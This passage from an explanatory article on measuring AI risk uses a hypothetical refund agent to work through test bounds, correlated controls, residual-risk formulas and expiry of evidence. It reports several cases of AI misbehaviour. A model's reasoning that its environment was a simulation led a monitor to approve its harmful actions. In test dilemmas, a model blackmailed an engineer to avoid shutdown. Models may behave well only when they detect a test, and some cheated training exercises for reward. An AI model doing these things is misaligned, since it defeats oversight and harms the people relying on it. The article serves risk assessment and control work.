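This *p* is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications.

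| Independent tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5%, or about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

After 30 tests without a miss, the filter may still miss about 10% of false claims. A filter with a higher miss rate would pass all 30 tests less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the filter probably misses 10%, or that there is a 95% chance that its true miss rate is lower.

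A single miss raises the upper bound considerably. If the filter had blocked 29 of the 30 claims, the observed miss rate would be 3.3%, but the upper bound would be about 15%. With one miss in 300 claims, the upper bound would be 1.6%.

If the retailer ran 300 ordinary claims through the system and no wrong payment got out, it could conclude that the system as a whole pays wrongly on less than 1% of claims. But the agent makes mistakes on only about 2% of claims, so the filter would have had about six wrong payments to stop. With six tests, the retailer could conclude only that the filter's miss rate is below 39%. To test the filter properly, the retailer therefore has to plant failures instead of waiting for them to occur.

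The rule also shows that some failure rates are too low to support by testing alone in practice. To support a claim that its agent discloses a customer's address in no more than one case in a million, the retailer would need three million clean tests, which is most of a year's claims. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a model fails on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. After 520 clean prompts, the probability that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%.

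Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that current test suites are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Developers need other kinds of evidence for the rare ones. The retailer can get such evidence for addresses by having its server limit each query to the logged-in customer and testing that check much as it tests the payment cap.

### When 300 tests are fewer than they look

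The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the staff write 30 fraudulent stories and word each one ten ways, which makes 300 tests. If the filter reacts only to the story, ten versions of it provide no more information than one. The retailer then effectively has 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5%, not 1%. If the wording matters a little, the correct bound lies between the two.

AI companies count their tests in different units. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several published results. One from OpenAI counts repeated attempts at a single task. One from Anthropic counts tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each, and one for Google's Gemini allows 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. Readers therefore can't simply use these numbers as *n* in the formula. A reported failure rate of 0% is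 even less useful without the number of tests, because it may be a small rate rounded down.

Test results need more careful interpretation when a harm takes several steps, because the risk depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous four-step task in which the agent fails all ten tests of each step. They calculate how many attempts it could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

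The retailer is closer to the second case. A fraudster who gets a false account past the identity check keeps it after the filter blocks a claim, and can immediately try another story.

### Controls that fail together

The retailer might add a monitor, another AI model that reviews the agent's decisions and can cancel a payment. The retailer can multiply the miss rates of the filter and the monitor only if the monitor is no more likely to miss wrong payments that the filter missed than other wrong payments. In that case, if each misses 10% of wrong payments, 1% get past both.

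For 1,000 wrong payments, the possible results include:

| How the misses are related | Missed by the filter | Missed by the monitor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Independent | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Moderately related (correlation 0.3) | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| They always coincide | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the miss rates are *a* and *b* and the correlation between the misses is *r*, the share missed by both is

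*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

With both rates at 10%, this is 1% plus 9% times the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3 it is 3.7%, so almost four times as many wrong payments get through as we would expect from multiplying the two rates. In the last row of the table, the monitor doesn't reduce the number of wrong payments that get through.

A hidden common cause can produce the result in that last row. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which one hidden condition decides whether all attempts succeed or all fail. If the condition holds 10% of the time, two steps that each succeed 10% of the time are both completed 10% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if the steps were independent. For the retailer, the condition might be a new fraud story that neither AI model recognises.

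AI controls have several likely common causes of failure. Companies often build a monitor on the same model as the agent it watches, or on a closely related one, so the two may have the same blind spots. They may also run on the same servers, in which case an infrastructure fault like Anthropic's in 2025 would affect both at the same time. A monitor that reads the agent's explanation of its decision may also accept the same bad reasoning.

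Anthropic found evidence of that last problem when it replayed the 2026 incidents through its monitoring. One monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the same monitor flagged about 50%. The experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining misses occurred because the same company trained both models.

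Claude Code's auto mode, another control, checks each action before it happens. It did better on that incident but worse on a different one. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those by an unreleased research model. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise. The later review would have caught that run, but probably only because the model identified the harm in what it wrote.

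Each control therefore largely failed on one of the three incidents, but together they would have caught all three. This is encouraging and supports combining controls that monitor different things. But three cases are so few that, by the formula for clean tests, the pair could still miss up to 63% of such incidents.

COSO's guidance recommends cross-checking an AI system's output with "independent" models. Models from different suppliers aren't necessarily independent, but the retailer doesn't have to assume they are if it tests the controls together. If it sends 300 wrong payments through the filter and the monitor and none gets past both, the 1% bound applies to the pair, whether or not they tend to miss the same payments.

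The same problem can arise between the agent and the filter. Staff wrote the 30 claims that the filter blocked, and the agent would have refused most of them anyway, so blocking those prevents no further losses. The filter needs to stop the false claims that the agent approves, but a filter built on a similar model may well miss them too. The retailer therefore runs the filter on 300 false claims that the agent approved in testing, and the filter blocks 150. The risk assessment should use the effectiveness estimated from this test, which is about 50%, with a 95% lower bound of about 45%.

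### Whether the results carry over to real use

Even a large test with independent cases shows only how well a control works under the test's conditions. In one of COSO's examples, a legal team's AI tool for finding certain clauses in contracts is accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. The retailer would have a similar problem if its 300 claims were all in fluent English and many of its customers' messages were not. People also adapt to safeguards, so a control that worked well in a test may stop fewer failures once it is in use.

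Training a system on cases like those in its test can make the test score misleading. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the test cases. Training it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

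Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved results on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on automated audits that the researchers had kept separate from the training. The test therefore became less useful, because a low score no longer indicated good behaviour elsewhere.

The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical problem and asks for advice. These conversations improved the test score as much as the largest set of dilemmas did, with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audit. Training can therefore improve behaviour in general, but a test that resembles the training can't show whether it has.

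The retailer could easily make the same mistake. If its engineers study the 150 claims that got past the filter, add rules to block them and run the same test again, the score might rise to 100%. They could find out whether the filter had improved only by testing it on claims that nobody had used to adjust it.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If it behaves well only then, more tests of the same kind don't help, because 30,000 clean results would show only how it behaves under test. Anthropic warns that models may learn to behave this way.

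Tests can also overstate the risk. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of the Mythos 5 test and ran each model through them 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The rates might be lower in a setting that the models took to be real. They might also be higher than in ordinary use because the software running the test was set up to provoke bad behaviour. The figures suggest that Mythos 5 is worse than the newer models, but they can't serve as failure rates in a risk assessment.

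Small differences between test results can matter too. During Mythos 5's development, Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for respecting limits and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, so the tests could not distinguish a real decline from chance. Employees found this version more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

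### People as a control

Human review of AI output deserves the same scrutiny as a filter, because reviewers make mistakes and can't look at everything. Many organisations would rely on it to resolve all these doubts about AI controls.

In 2026, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating, and human reviewers then decided whether each flag was correct. Anthropic found that the reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty exercises in use for longer. At the time, the company was producing exercises faster than its systems could vet them. At the end of August, it was still tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Anthropic doesn't say what share of correct flags the reviewers rejected, so other organizations can't use its experience to estimate how many correct flags their own reviewers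 would catch.

Reviewers can also correctly identify a problem without affecting the decision. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway. This is why the PCAOB's test of operation includes checking whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority as well as competence.

The retailer's clerks also need to see the order and delivery records. If they read only the agent's summary ("parcel lost, customer eligible"), a false summary will mislead them just as an agent's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. COSO treats a manager who approves an AI system's work by reading only its output as relying on the AI. A manager who repeats the work from the original documents does not rely on it in the same way.

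To measure the clerks' catch rate, the retailer can mix 30 wrong payments into their normal work without telling them which ones they are. If they catch 24, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% lower bound is 64% because the sample is small.

This rate applies only to payments that the clerks check. If each check takes a minute, checking all 10,000 daily claims would take 167 hours, or about 21 clerks on eight-hour shifts. The retailer might instead check a random 5% of the payments that pass the filter. The clerks would then see 5% of the wrong payments that pass the filter and catch 80% of those, so they would stop only 4% of the wrong payments that reach this stage. A risk assessment that listed "human review, 80% effective" would overstate the clerks' contribution twentyfold.

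Choosing more carefully which payments the clerks check would help more than training the clerks to be perfect, which would raise the share of wrong payments they stop only from 4% to 5%. If the retailer could find a warning sign, such as a new account or a changed delivery address, that picked out 5% of payments containing half of the wrong ones, the same clerks with the same catch rate would stop 40% of wrong payments. The retailer would have to test the warning sign too, using false claims that the agent had approved and the filter had missed.

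## Calculating the residual risk and deciding whether to accept it

The retailer now has a figure for inherent loss, $20,000 a day, and test results for two controls. The filter stops about half of the agent's wrong payments, and the clerks' random checks stop about 4% of those that get past it. The retailer still has to combine these figures into a residual rating, and the common methods can produce very different ratings.

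### Points, bands and weights

The crudest method is to score the inherent risk out of 25, score the controls, and subtract the second number from the first. If "strong" controls earn 10 points, a risk of 20 falls to 10 and a risk of 12 falls to 2, so the same controls seem to remove half of one risk and five-sixths of the other. A risk of 8 would fall to −2, which most forms would show as zero. No test supports any of these results, because a point doesn't stand for a number of failures or an amount of money.

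Other assessors lower the rating by a band, say from "high" to "medium", when they think the controls are good enough. This lets an experienced person use evidence that a formula would leave out, such as a supplier's habit of making unannounced changes. But the record then contains only the two ratings, so if the filter later turns out to stop 30% of wrong payments instead of 50%, nobody can tell whether "medium" is still right.

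A third method multiplies the inherent risk by the share of failures that the controls don't stop. The arithmetic is sound if the share has been measured and the loss is in dollars. Many forms assume a share instead of measuring it, for example by treating any "strong" control as stopping 80% of failures. Canada's questionnaire similarly takes 15% off the score of any department with enough mitigation points, regardless of which mitigations the points came from.

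### What a composite score measures

Some methods use residual risk as one part of a larger score. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) propose a score from 0 to 1 for each of 29 kinds of AI failure, such as leaks of personal data. They say they sorted more than 1,200 reported incidents into these groups, but the counts they print add up to 624.

The calculation starts with a likelihood *L* and an impact *I*, each out of 5, and puts their product through a curve:

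*U* = 1 − e^(−3*LI*/25)

It then adds five other numbers, each between 0 and 1, using weights that the researchers chose:

score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*

*C* is the sensitivity of the setting, *G* the strictness of oversight, *T* the technical exposure, *E* the system's public reach, and *R* the risk left after safeguards.

For a general-purpose chatbot, the researchers set these five at 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60. Together they contribute about 0.438 to the score before likelihood and impact are counted. One kind of failure, "feedback loop abuse", has a likelihood of 0 and still scores 0.438. "Discriminatory outcomes" has the highest possible likelihood and impact and scores 0.770. Every failure of that chatbot must score between those two numbers, so none can be rated "minimal" (below 0.30) or "critical" (0.85 or more).

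Better controls hardly change the risk scores. If the chatbot's safeguards became perfect and *R* fell from 0.60 to 0, each score would drop by 0.09. Discriminatory outcomes would still be rated a "moderate" risk at 0.68, even if the safeguards prevented every one of them. Stricter oversight raises the score, because a company whose AI processes pass external audits gets a higher *G* than one with informal arrangements.

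Another weakness is that the likelihoods come from the number of reported incidents of each kind, not from how often a system fails per use. The curve also shrinks the differences between the worst combinations, although Muhammad and colleagues want it to make them stand out. Raising *LI* from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to *U*, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. The scores barely move in their simulations, mostly because they varied the inputs only within narrow ranges.

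The number therefore measures something like how much attention a type of failure deserves, which may help an organisation decide what to examine first. The retailer can't use it to calculate how much money its filter saves. Organisations can change the weights, but the formula would still add the factors, which is the main problem. A wrong payment costs the retailer money only if the agent makes the mistake *and* the controls miss it, so the chances of those two events should be multiplied.

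### Failure, harm and severity

Srivastava multiplies them, using a formula that builds on earlier work with a co-author, Sah:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that the failure leads to harm despite the controls × average severity of that harm

This identity follows from the rules of probability and holds for any system. The estimates that go into it can still be wrong, and each needs its own evidence. The retailer can measure the first factor on ordinary claims, but it has to measure the second on failures alone, as it did when it ran the filter on false claims the agent had approved. The third factor covers only the harms that get past the controls.

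For the refund agent, the filter lets through 50% of wrong payments and the clerks let through 96% of those, which leaves 48%. The expected loss is 2% × 48% × $100, or $0.96, per claim, and $9,600 a day for 10,000 claims. The $100 may need correcting, because if the filter catches large false claims more often than small ones, the remaining wrong payments will average less than $100.

The formula covers only harm that begins with a failure. Srivastava uses a separate calculation, with no failure term, for harm the agent causes by correctly following a bad policy. This calculation requires evidence about what happened to the customers.

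Misuse also has its own calculation, which multiplies the chance of an attempt, the chance that it succeeds against the controls, and the average severity. The chance of an attempt is hard to estimate because people change how often they try in response to the controls. Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 false claims a day and 5% succeed, costing a total of $5,000 a day. A new filter halves their success rate. The daily loss falls to $2,500 if they send the same number of claims, and further if some give up. If they send twice as many claims to make up the difference, the loss stays at $5,000.

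When the agent pays a false claim, that is both a misuse and a failure, so adding the losses from each may count the same money twice. When the overlap is unknown, Srivastava uses a range from the larger loss to the sum of both. Before controls, failures cost $20,000 a day and misuse costs $5,000, so the range is $20,000 to $25,000 a day.

Srivastava requires assessors to record residual risk either as an upper bound or as an explicit statement that they have no estimate, and never as zero by default. In Srivastava's invented example, testers try 25 times to force through a refund above the limit, and all 25 attempts fail. The upper bound on the success rate is 13.7%, by a slightly stricter calculation than the one used above for clean tests. This exceeds the highest acceptable rate, set beforehand at 10%, so the testers can't yet conclude that the control works. An independent reviewer then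 makes 60 attempts, which also all fail. This lowers the bound to 6%, which is enough to accept the claim for a small pilot. Harm caused by the refund policy itself is recorded as having no data.

This rule prevents the common mistake of counting blank cells as zero when adding up a column of losses. Srivastava is equally strict about insurance, which doesn't count as reducing harm because it moves the loss to somebody else.

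The method is still untested, and Srivastava lists seven hypotheses to check, including whether teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost. This is common in the field. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reports that current approaches often remain theoretical or specific to one domain. The identity is only arithmetic and needs no trial, but it is unclear whether ordinary risk teams can estimate the middle factor well enough to make the calculation worthwhile.

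### The refund agent before and after an update

A loss of $9,600 a day is still large. Suppose the retailer improves the filter and replaces the clerks' random checks with the AI monitor. In separate tests, the filter and the monitor each miss 10% of wrong payments. If their misses are independent, 1% of wrong payments get past both and the retailer loses $200 a day. If they miss the same payments, 10% get past both and the retailer loses $2,000 a day.

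The developer then updates the model. Wrong payments rise from 2% to 5% of claims, and many are of a kind new to the controls, so each control now misses 20%.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments per day | 200 | 500 |
| Loss without either control | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Share missed by each control | 10% | 20% |
| Residual loss if misses are independent | $200 | $2,000 |
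| Residual loss if misses coincide | $2,000 | $10,000 |

The inherent loss grew by a factor of 2.5, but the residual loss grew by a factor of five if the controls' misses coincide and ten if they are independent. The residual loss grew faster because each control's miss rate doubled, which doubles the share that gets past both controls if the misses coincide and quadruples it if they are independent.

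A fixed discount would hide this. If the retailer had assumed before the update that its controls always remove 99% of the loss, it would now expect to lose $500 a day, a quarter of the true figure even if the misses are independent. If it had assumed 90%, it would expect to lose $5,000 a day when the true loss could be $10,000. A fixed discount assumes that the controls stay as good as they were while the agent gets worse. That assumption is least likely to hold when the agent and its controls run on the same model, because one update can weaken all of them.

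Under Srivastava's rule, the rating before the update should be $2,000, not $200, unless the retailer has tested the two controls together. Strictly, it should be even higher, because the 10% miss rates are estimates from samples and their upper bounds are above 10%.

### When a control adds risk

A control can also do harm. The risk-management blog Causal Capital gives the example of a filter for fraudulent sales, which lets some bad sales through and blocks some good ones. Both errors cost money, and together they can make the residual risk higher than the inherent risk.

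This could easily happen to the retailer. Suppose its customers make 8,000 genuine claims a day, and the original filter wrongly blocks 2% of them. Each of those 160 mistakes costs $75 in staff time and lost business, or $12,000 a day. The filter saves $10,000 a day by stopping half of the wrong payments. With the filter, the retailer loses $22,000 a day, compared with $20,000 without it. A test that used only false claims would not reveal this, and the $12,000 doesn't include the harm to customers who wait three weeks for a refund.

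The safeguards that developers train into a model can also have side effects. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to stop it from producing harmful ones. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that this can also make the model more sycophantic, and that the risk owner may decide to accept that. The assessment then needs a separate entry for sycophancy, because lowering only the rating for harmful answers would record the improvement but leave out the side effect.

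### Forty low ratings and one model

Residual ratings usually cover one system at a time. Suppose the retailer runs 40 systems on the same rented model, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs $500,000. The expected loss from each is $5,000 a year, which a committee would call low. Across all 40 it is $200,000 a year, whether or not the failures are connected.

Nearly everything else about the combined risk depends on whether the systems' failures are connected. If the systems fail independently, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is about 0.75%. If a single faulty update causes all of the failures, there is a 1% chance of losing $20 million in one day. Forty committees could each approve a low risk without any of them seeing this combined risk.

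The danger is realistic, since the flattering version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users within two days, whatever they were using it for. To catch such cases, Srivastava asks for a *stressed loss*, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario whose assumptions the assessor lists. The assessor doesn't need to estimate the scenario's probability, but does ask whether the organisation could survive it, which a low expected loss doesn't show.

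The retailer therefore needs to keep a list of which systems use which model, and to rate each group of systems that shares a model as well as each system. The owner of the refund agent can't do this alone, because the other 39 systems belong to other people. A spare model from another supplier would reduce the stressed loss only if the retailer had already tested its systems on that model.

### Who accepts the risk, and against what

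Someone now has to decide whether the residual risk is tolerable. Suppose that, before the tests, the retailer's board set a limit of $1,000 a day. Before the update, the agent's residual loss is between $200 and $2,000 a day, so it may be well below the limit or twice the limit. The manager who wants to launch the agent will prefer the lower figure. For any system that could do serious or irreversible harm, Srivastava therefore requires approval from someone who neither owns nor evaluated it.

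A small test can settle the question. The residual loss stays under $1,000 if fewer than 5% of wrong payments get past both controls. By the earlier formula, the retailer could show this with 95% confidence if it sent 59 wrong payments through the two controls and none got past both.

Australia's Department of Finance will not approve any use of AI that still carries a medium or high risk after safeguards, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*. If the residual risk is uncertain or poorly understood, the department defers the launch. It has an AI governance committee of senior executives, and it reports any proposal rated high risk to the Digital Transformation Agency.

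The rule is easy to apply and treats ignorance as a reason to wait, which many tools fail to do. But the result depends on where "low" ends, and an official who badly wants a system has a reason to describe its risk as low. The rule as stated also ignores what the AI would replace. If human clerks at the refund desk made wrong payments worth $3,000 a day, an agent that lost $2,000 a day would be an improvement, even if its rating was "medium". Srivastava accounts for this by measuring the loss against a stated alternative, so the added loss can be negative.

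*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires that, for high-risk AI systems, the risk left by each hazard and the overall residual risk both be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that will use the system. It must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds that it set in advance.

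These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. The retailer's refund agent is probably not on the list, but software for sorting job applicants would be.

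Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets it using a principle from British safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, the owner of a risk may stop reducing it only when the next step would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, but the phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, and a strict court might not read a cost limit into it.

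The principle is usually applied to the risk of injury, but the retailer's financial losses can illustrate it. Having clerks check every payment would take 167 hours a day, or about $5,000 at $30 an hour. If the residual loss is $2,000 and the clerks catch 80% of it, they save $1,600. The checks then cost about three times what they save, and people could disagree about whether that is "grossly" more. If the loss reaches $10,000 after the update, the same clerks save $8,000, and the retailer has no good reason to do without them, even though a fixed limit of $10,000 would have let it accept the loss.

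### Arguing the case instead of stating a rating

In some industries, the person who accepts a risk expects a safety case as well as a rating. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins and colleagues say safety cases were first formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers list the hazards, eliminate the ones they can, reduce the others, and document the risk that remains. The risk's owner then decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

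A safety case for the refund agent might start with the claim that wrong payments cost less than $1,000 a day. Below it would come the narrower claims that it depends on:

- The agent pays wrongly on no more than 2% of claims.
- Fewer than 5% of those payments get past both controls.
- The payment system refuses anything above $500.

Each of these claims needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence applies. Fifty-nine clean tests support the second claim only if the test payments resemble the real ones. If the retailer just rated the risk "low", it could skip explaining why the evidence applies.

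Feakins and colleagues think that the AI industry has borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Much of the work they review focuses on whether a finished model passes its tests before release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that tests are only one part of the case. They also criticise an AI safety case that claims a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack but gives no argument connecting the evidence to that claim. A badly done safety case becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

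OpenAI has since moved some way towards the older practice. In September 2026, it said that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any major reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. This would bring the safety argument forward into development. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes different safeguards for each stage: sandboxes that contain a model during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while the company's own staff use it, and protection against misuse and misalignment once it is public.

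OpenAI decides for itself whether a model's residual risk is acceptable. Under its 2025 framework, which it is rewriting, a group of its leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This separates the advice from the decision, but everyone involved belongs to the organisation that wants to release the model.

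### The judgement inside "acceptable"

Better evidence can't settle how much harm people should have to tolerate. Teichmann says that deciding how much bias or intrusion on privacy is acceptable as residual risk means weighing those harms against AI's benefits, which takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis. A rating can hide that judgement, because "low residual risk" sounds like a measurement even though somebody chose where "low" ends. In CORTEX, the decision to give the sensitivity of the setting a weight of 0.15 likewise looks like part of the arithmetic.

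The total loss also doesn't show who bears it. Imagine two filters that each leave a loss of $2,000 a day. With the first, the retailer pays $2,000 in false claims. The second stops every false claim but refuses $2,000 of genuine ones, mostly from customers who write poor English. The retailer's managers can reasonably accept the first loss because the money is the company's, but the customers who bear the second never agreed to it. Feakins and colleagues say that the people affected, including users and regulators, need to take part in deciding how much residual risk to tolerate. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* made a similar case while the Act was being drafted. It called the European Commission's original test of acceptability unworkable and supported amendments that would add reasonableness, costs and benefits, and more involvement by stakeholders.

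Numbers are still useful. A customer or regulator can object to a limit of $1,000 a day, and ask who chose it and who pays, much more easily than they can object to a rating of "acceptable".

Residual risk is hard to calculate when the possible harm is extreme. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a system has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite, and so does the expected loss. They suggest that the "reasonably practicable" principle eases the problem, but it is hard to see how. No precaution costs grossly more than an infinite loss, so a developer following the principle could never stop adding precautions. Somebody would still have to decide what probability of catastrophe is tolerable, and on whose behalf.

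The retailer faces a small version of this problem with the four customer addresses that its agent might disclose each year. Srivastava does not accept an irreversible harm just because the expected loss is small, and Article 9 would require a separate judgement for each hazard if it applied to the agent. The board should therefore accept or refuse the address risk in a separate entry that names the people who could be hurt and the person who signed the decision. If the board approved one combined rating, it could accept a serious risk to a customer in hiding because the loss on refunds was low.

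## Keeping the ratings up to date as the system changes

The board's decision on the refund agent is based on October's tests, which covered one model version, one set of prompts and the claims customers were then sending. The developer's update later raised the residual loss at least fivefold, but nothing on the October form would have changed. The retailer needs a way to notice when a rating no longer describes the agent, and to work out how much of the rating to redo.

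### An expiry date for each piece of evidence

A test of the payment cap may stay valid for years, while one update can make a measurement of the agent's error rate worthless. Putting one review date on the whole assessment is the simplest routine, but it treats both alike. Srivastava dates each piece of evidence separately. Every test result gets its own record, with the claim it supports, the exact configuration and conditions, the date, the owner, the uncertainty and a review date. The record also lists the components the result depends on and the events that would invalidate the result before its review date.

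For the refund agent, the records might look like this:

| Evidence from October | Critical dependencies | Other relevant dependencies | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays wrongly on 2% of claims | Model, kinds of claim | System prompt | 90 days |
| Fewer than 5% of wrong payments get past both controls | Model, filter, monitor | System prompt, kinds of claim | 90 days |
| The payment system refuses anything above $500 | Payment system | None | 1 year |
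| The server limits each query to the logged-in customer | Server check | None | 1 year |

Under Srivastava's rules, an approval cannot outlast the earliest hard expiry date among the evidence it depends on. The board's October approval would therefore lapse in January unless somebody had repeated the tests in the first two rows. The agent may be no riskier in January than it was in December, but nobody would have recent evidence of that. A committee should then see the rating marked as "expired" instead of "low".

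The length of these periods is a matter of judgement. Srivastava suggests that the most serious and least certain risks get a daily check of warning signs, a weekly human review, a monthly retest of controls and approval for at most 90 days. The least serious get a monthly check, a yearly review and approval for 365 days. These periods are illustrations and do not come from data. For a rented model, the supplier's update history is a better guide. OpenAI released five major updates under the name GPT-4o in less than a year, so an error rate with a one-year expiry date would have covered several different models.

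### What a change cancels

If every change cancelled every result, the retailer would repeat all its tests whenever a manager corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt. Srivastava instead looks up the effect of a change from its size and from how strongly the evidence depends on the changed component:

| Size of the change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
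|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a stated deadline, but not a new decision, such as raising the payment limit. Evidence marked "invalid" cannot support any approval or decision, and the claim it supported becomes unresolved again.

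A major model update therefore invalidates the first two rows of the retailer's table but not the other two. The test of the two controls no longer counts because it used false claims that the old model had approved, and the new model may approve different ones. A minor change to the payment system would require retesting only the cap.

Deciding what depends on what is harder than reading the table. In Srivastava's hypothetical refund agent, a server check blocks refunds above the limit whatever the model writes, yet the test of that check lists the model as a critical dependency. One reason to list it is that a new model might split one $800 refund into two payments of $400, which the old test didn't cover. The retailer could leave the limit's record unchanged and add a separate one for total payments per claim.

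The size of a change is also open to argument. A supplier may call an update minor when it changes the handling of a whole class of claims, and in Vaid's experiments one routine-looking sentence in the instructions greatly increased cheating. The retailer would be safer treating any new model weights or added instruction as a major change until it has tested them, and keeping "patch" for edits such as spelling corrections. Srivastava acknowledges that the table also has no way to add up many small patches. Retesting after every fifth edit to the prompt, for example, would help.

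The agent can keep running while the evidence is invalid. The retailer could decide in advance to lower the payment limit to $50 until the new tests are finished and have clerks handle larger refunds. After the update described earlier, between 20 and 100 wrong payments a day get past the controls. At $50 each, they would cost at most $1,000 to $5,000 a day, half the loss under the usual limit. Honest customers with larger claims would wait longer, which is a reason to finish the tests quickly.

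### Triggers, announced and unannounced

A re-rating trigger is an event, fixed in advance, that requires somebody to make the ratings again. Fixing it in advance matters because the manager who wants to keep the agent running will otherwise decide, each time, whether the latest event was serious enough. The retailer's list might include:

- a new model version, supplier or cloud platform
- an instruction, tool or permission outside the approved range
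- a new country or type of goods, or twice the usual number of claims
- an error rate above 3% in monitoring
- a control that was off, or that failed a retest
- any disclosure of a customer's address
- evidence that has reached its expiry date

The retailer can foresee some of these events because it causes them, but others come without notice. Many suppliers let buyers request a fixed model version, which helps avoid unannounced model changes until the supplier retires that version. It doesn't protect against server faults or customers who learn new ways to trick the system.

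Two kinds of monitoring can find unannounced changes. Every night, the retailer sends the agent a fixed set of test claims with known answers through a test account. Clerks also check a random sample of the day's real claims against the order and delivery records. If errors rise on both, something in the system has probably changed. If they rise only on real claims, the customers have probably changed. As with the filter's test, the engineers must not use the nightly claims to adjust the agent.

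Monitoring reduces losses only if somebody acts on it. Srivastava multiplies the chances of detecting a failure, intervening in time and containing the harm through that intervention. If those are 90%, 50% and 80%, monitoring contains only 36% of failures. Raising detection to 100% would increase that to 40%, while always intervening in time would increase it to 72%. A retailer with a good dashboard but nobody on duty at weekends should therefore hire weekend staff before improving the dashboard.

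### How many cases it takes to notice

Suppose the retailer wants to know whether its agent's error rate has risen from *p*₁ to *p*₂. It checks *n* claims from the old version and *n* from the new one. The usual approximation for the number it needs is

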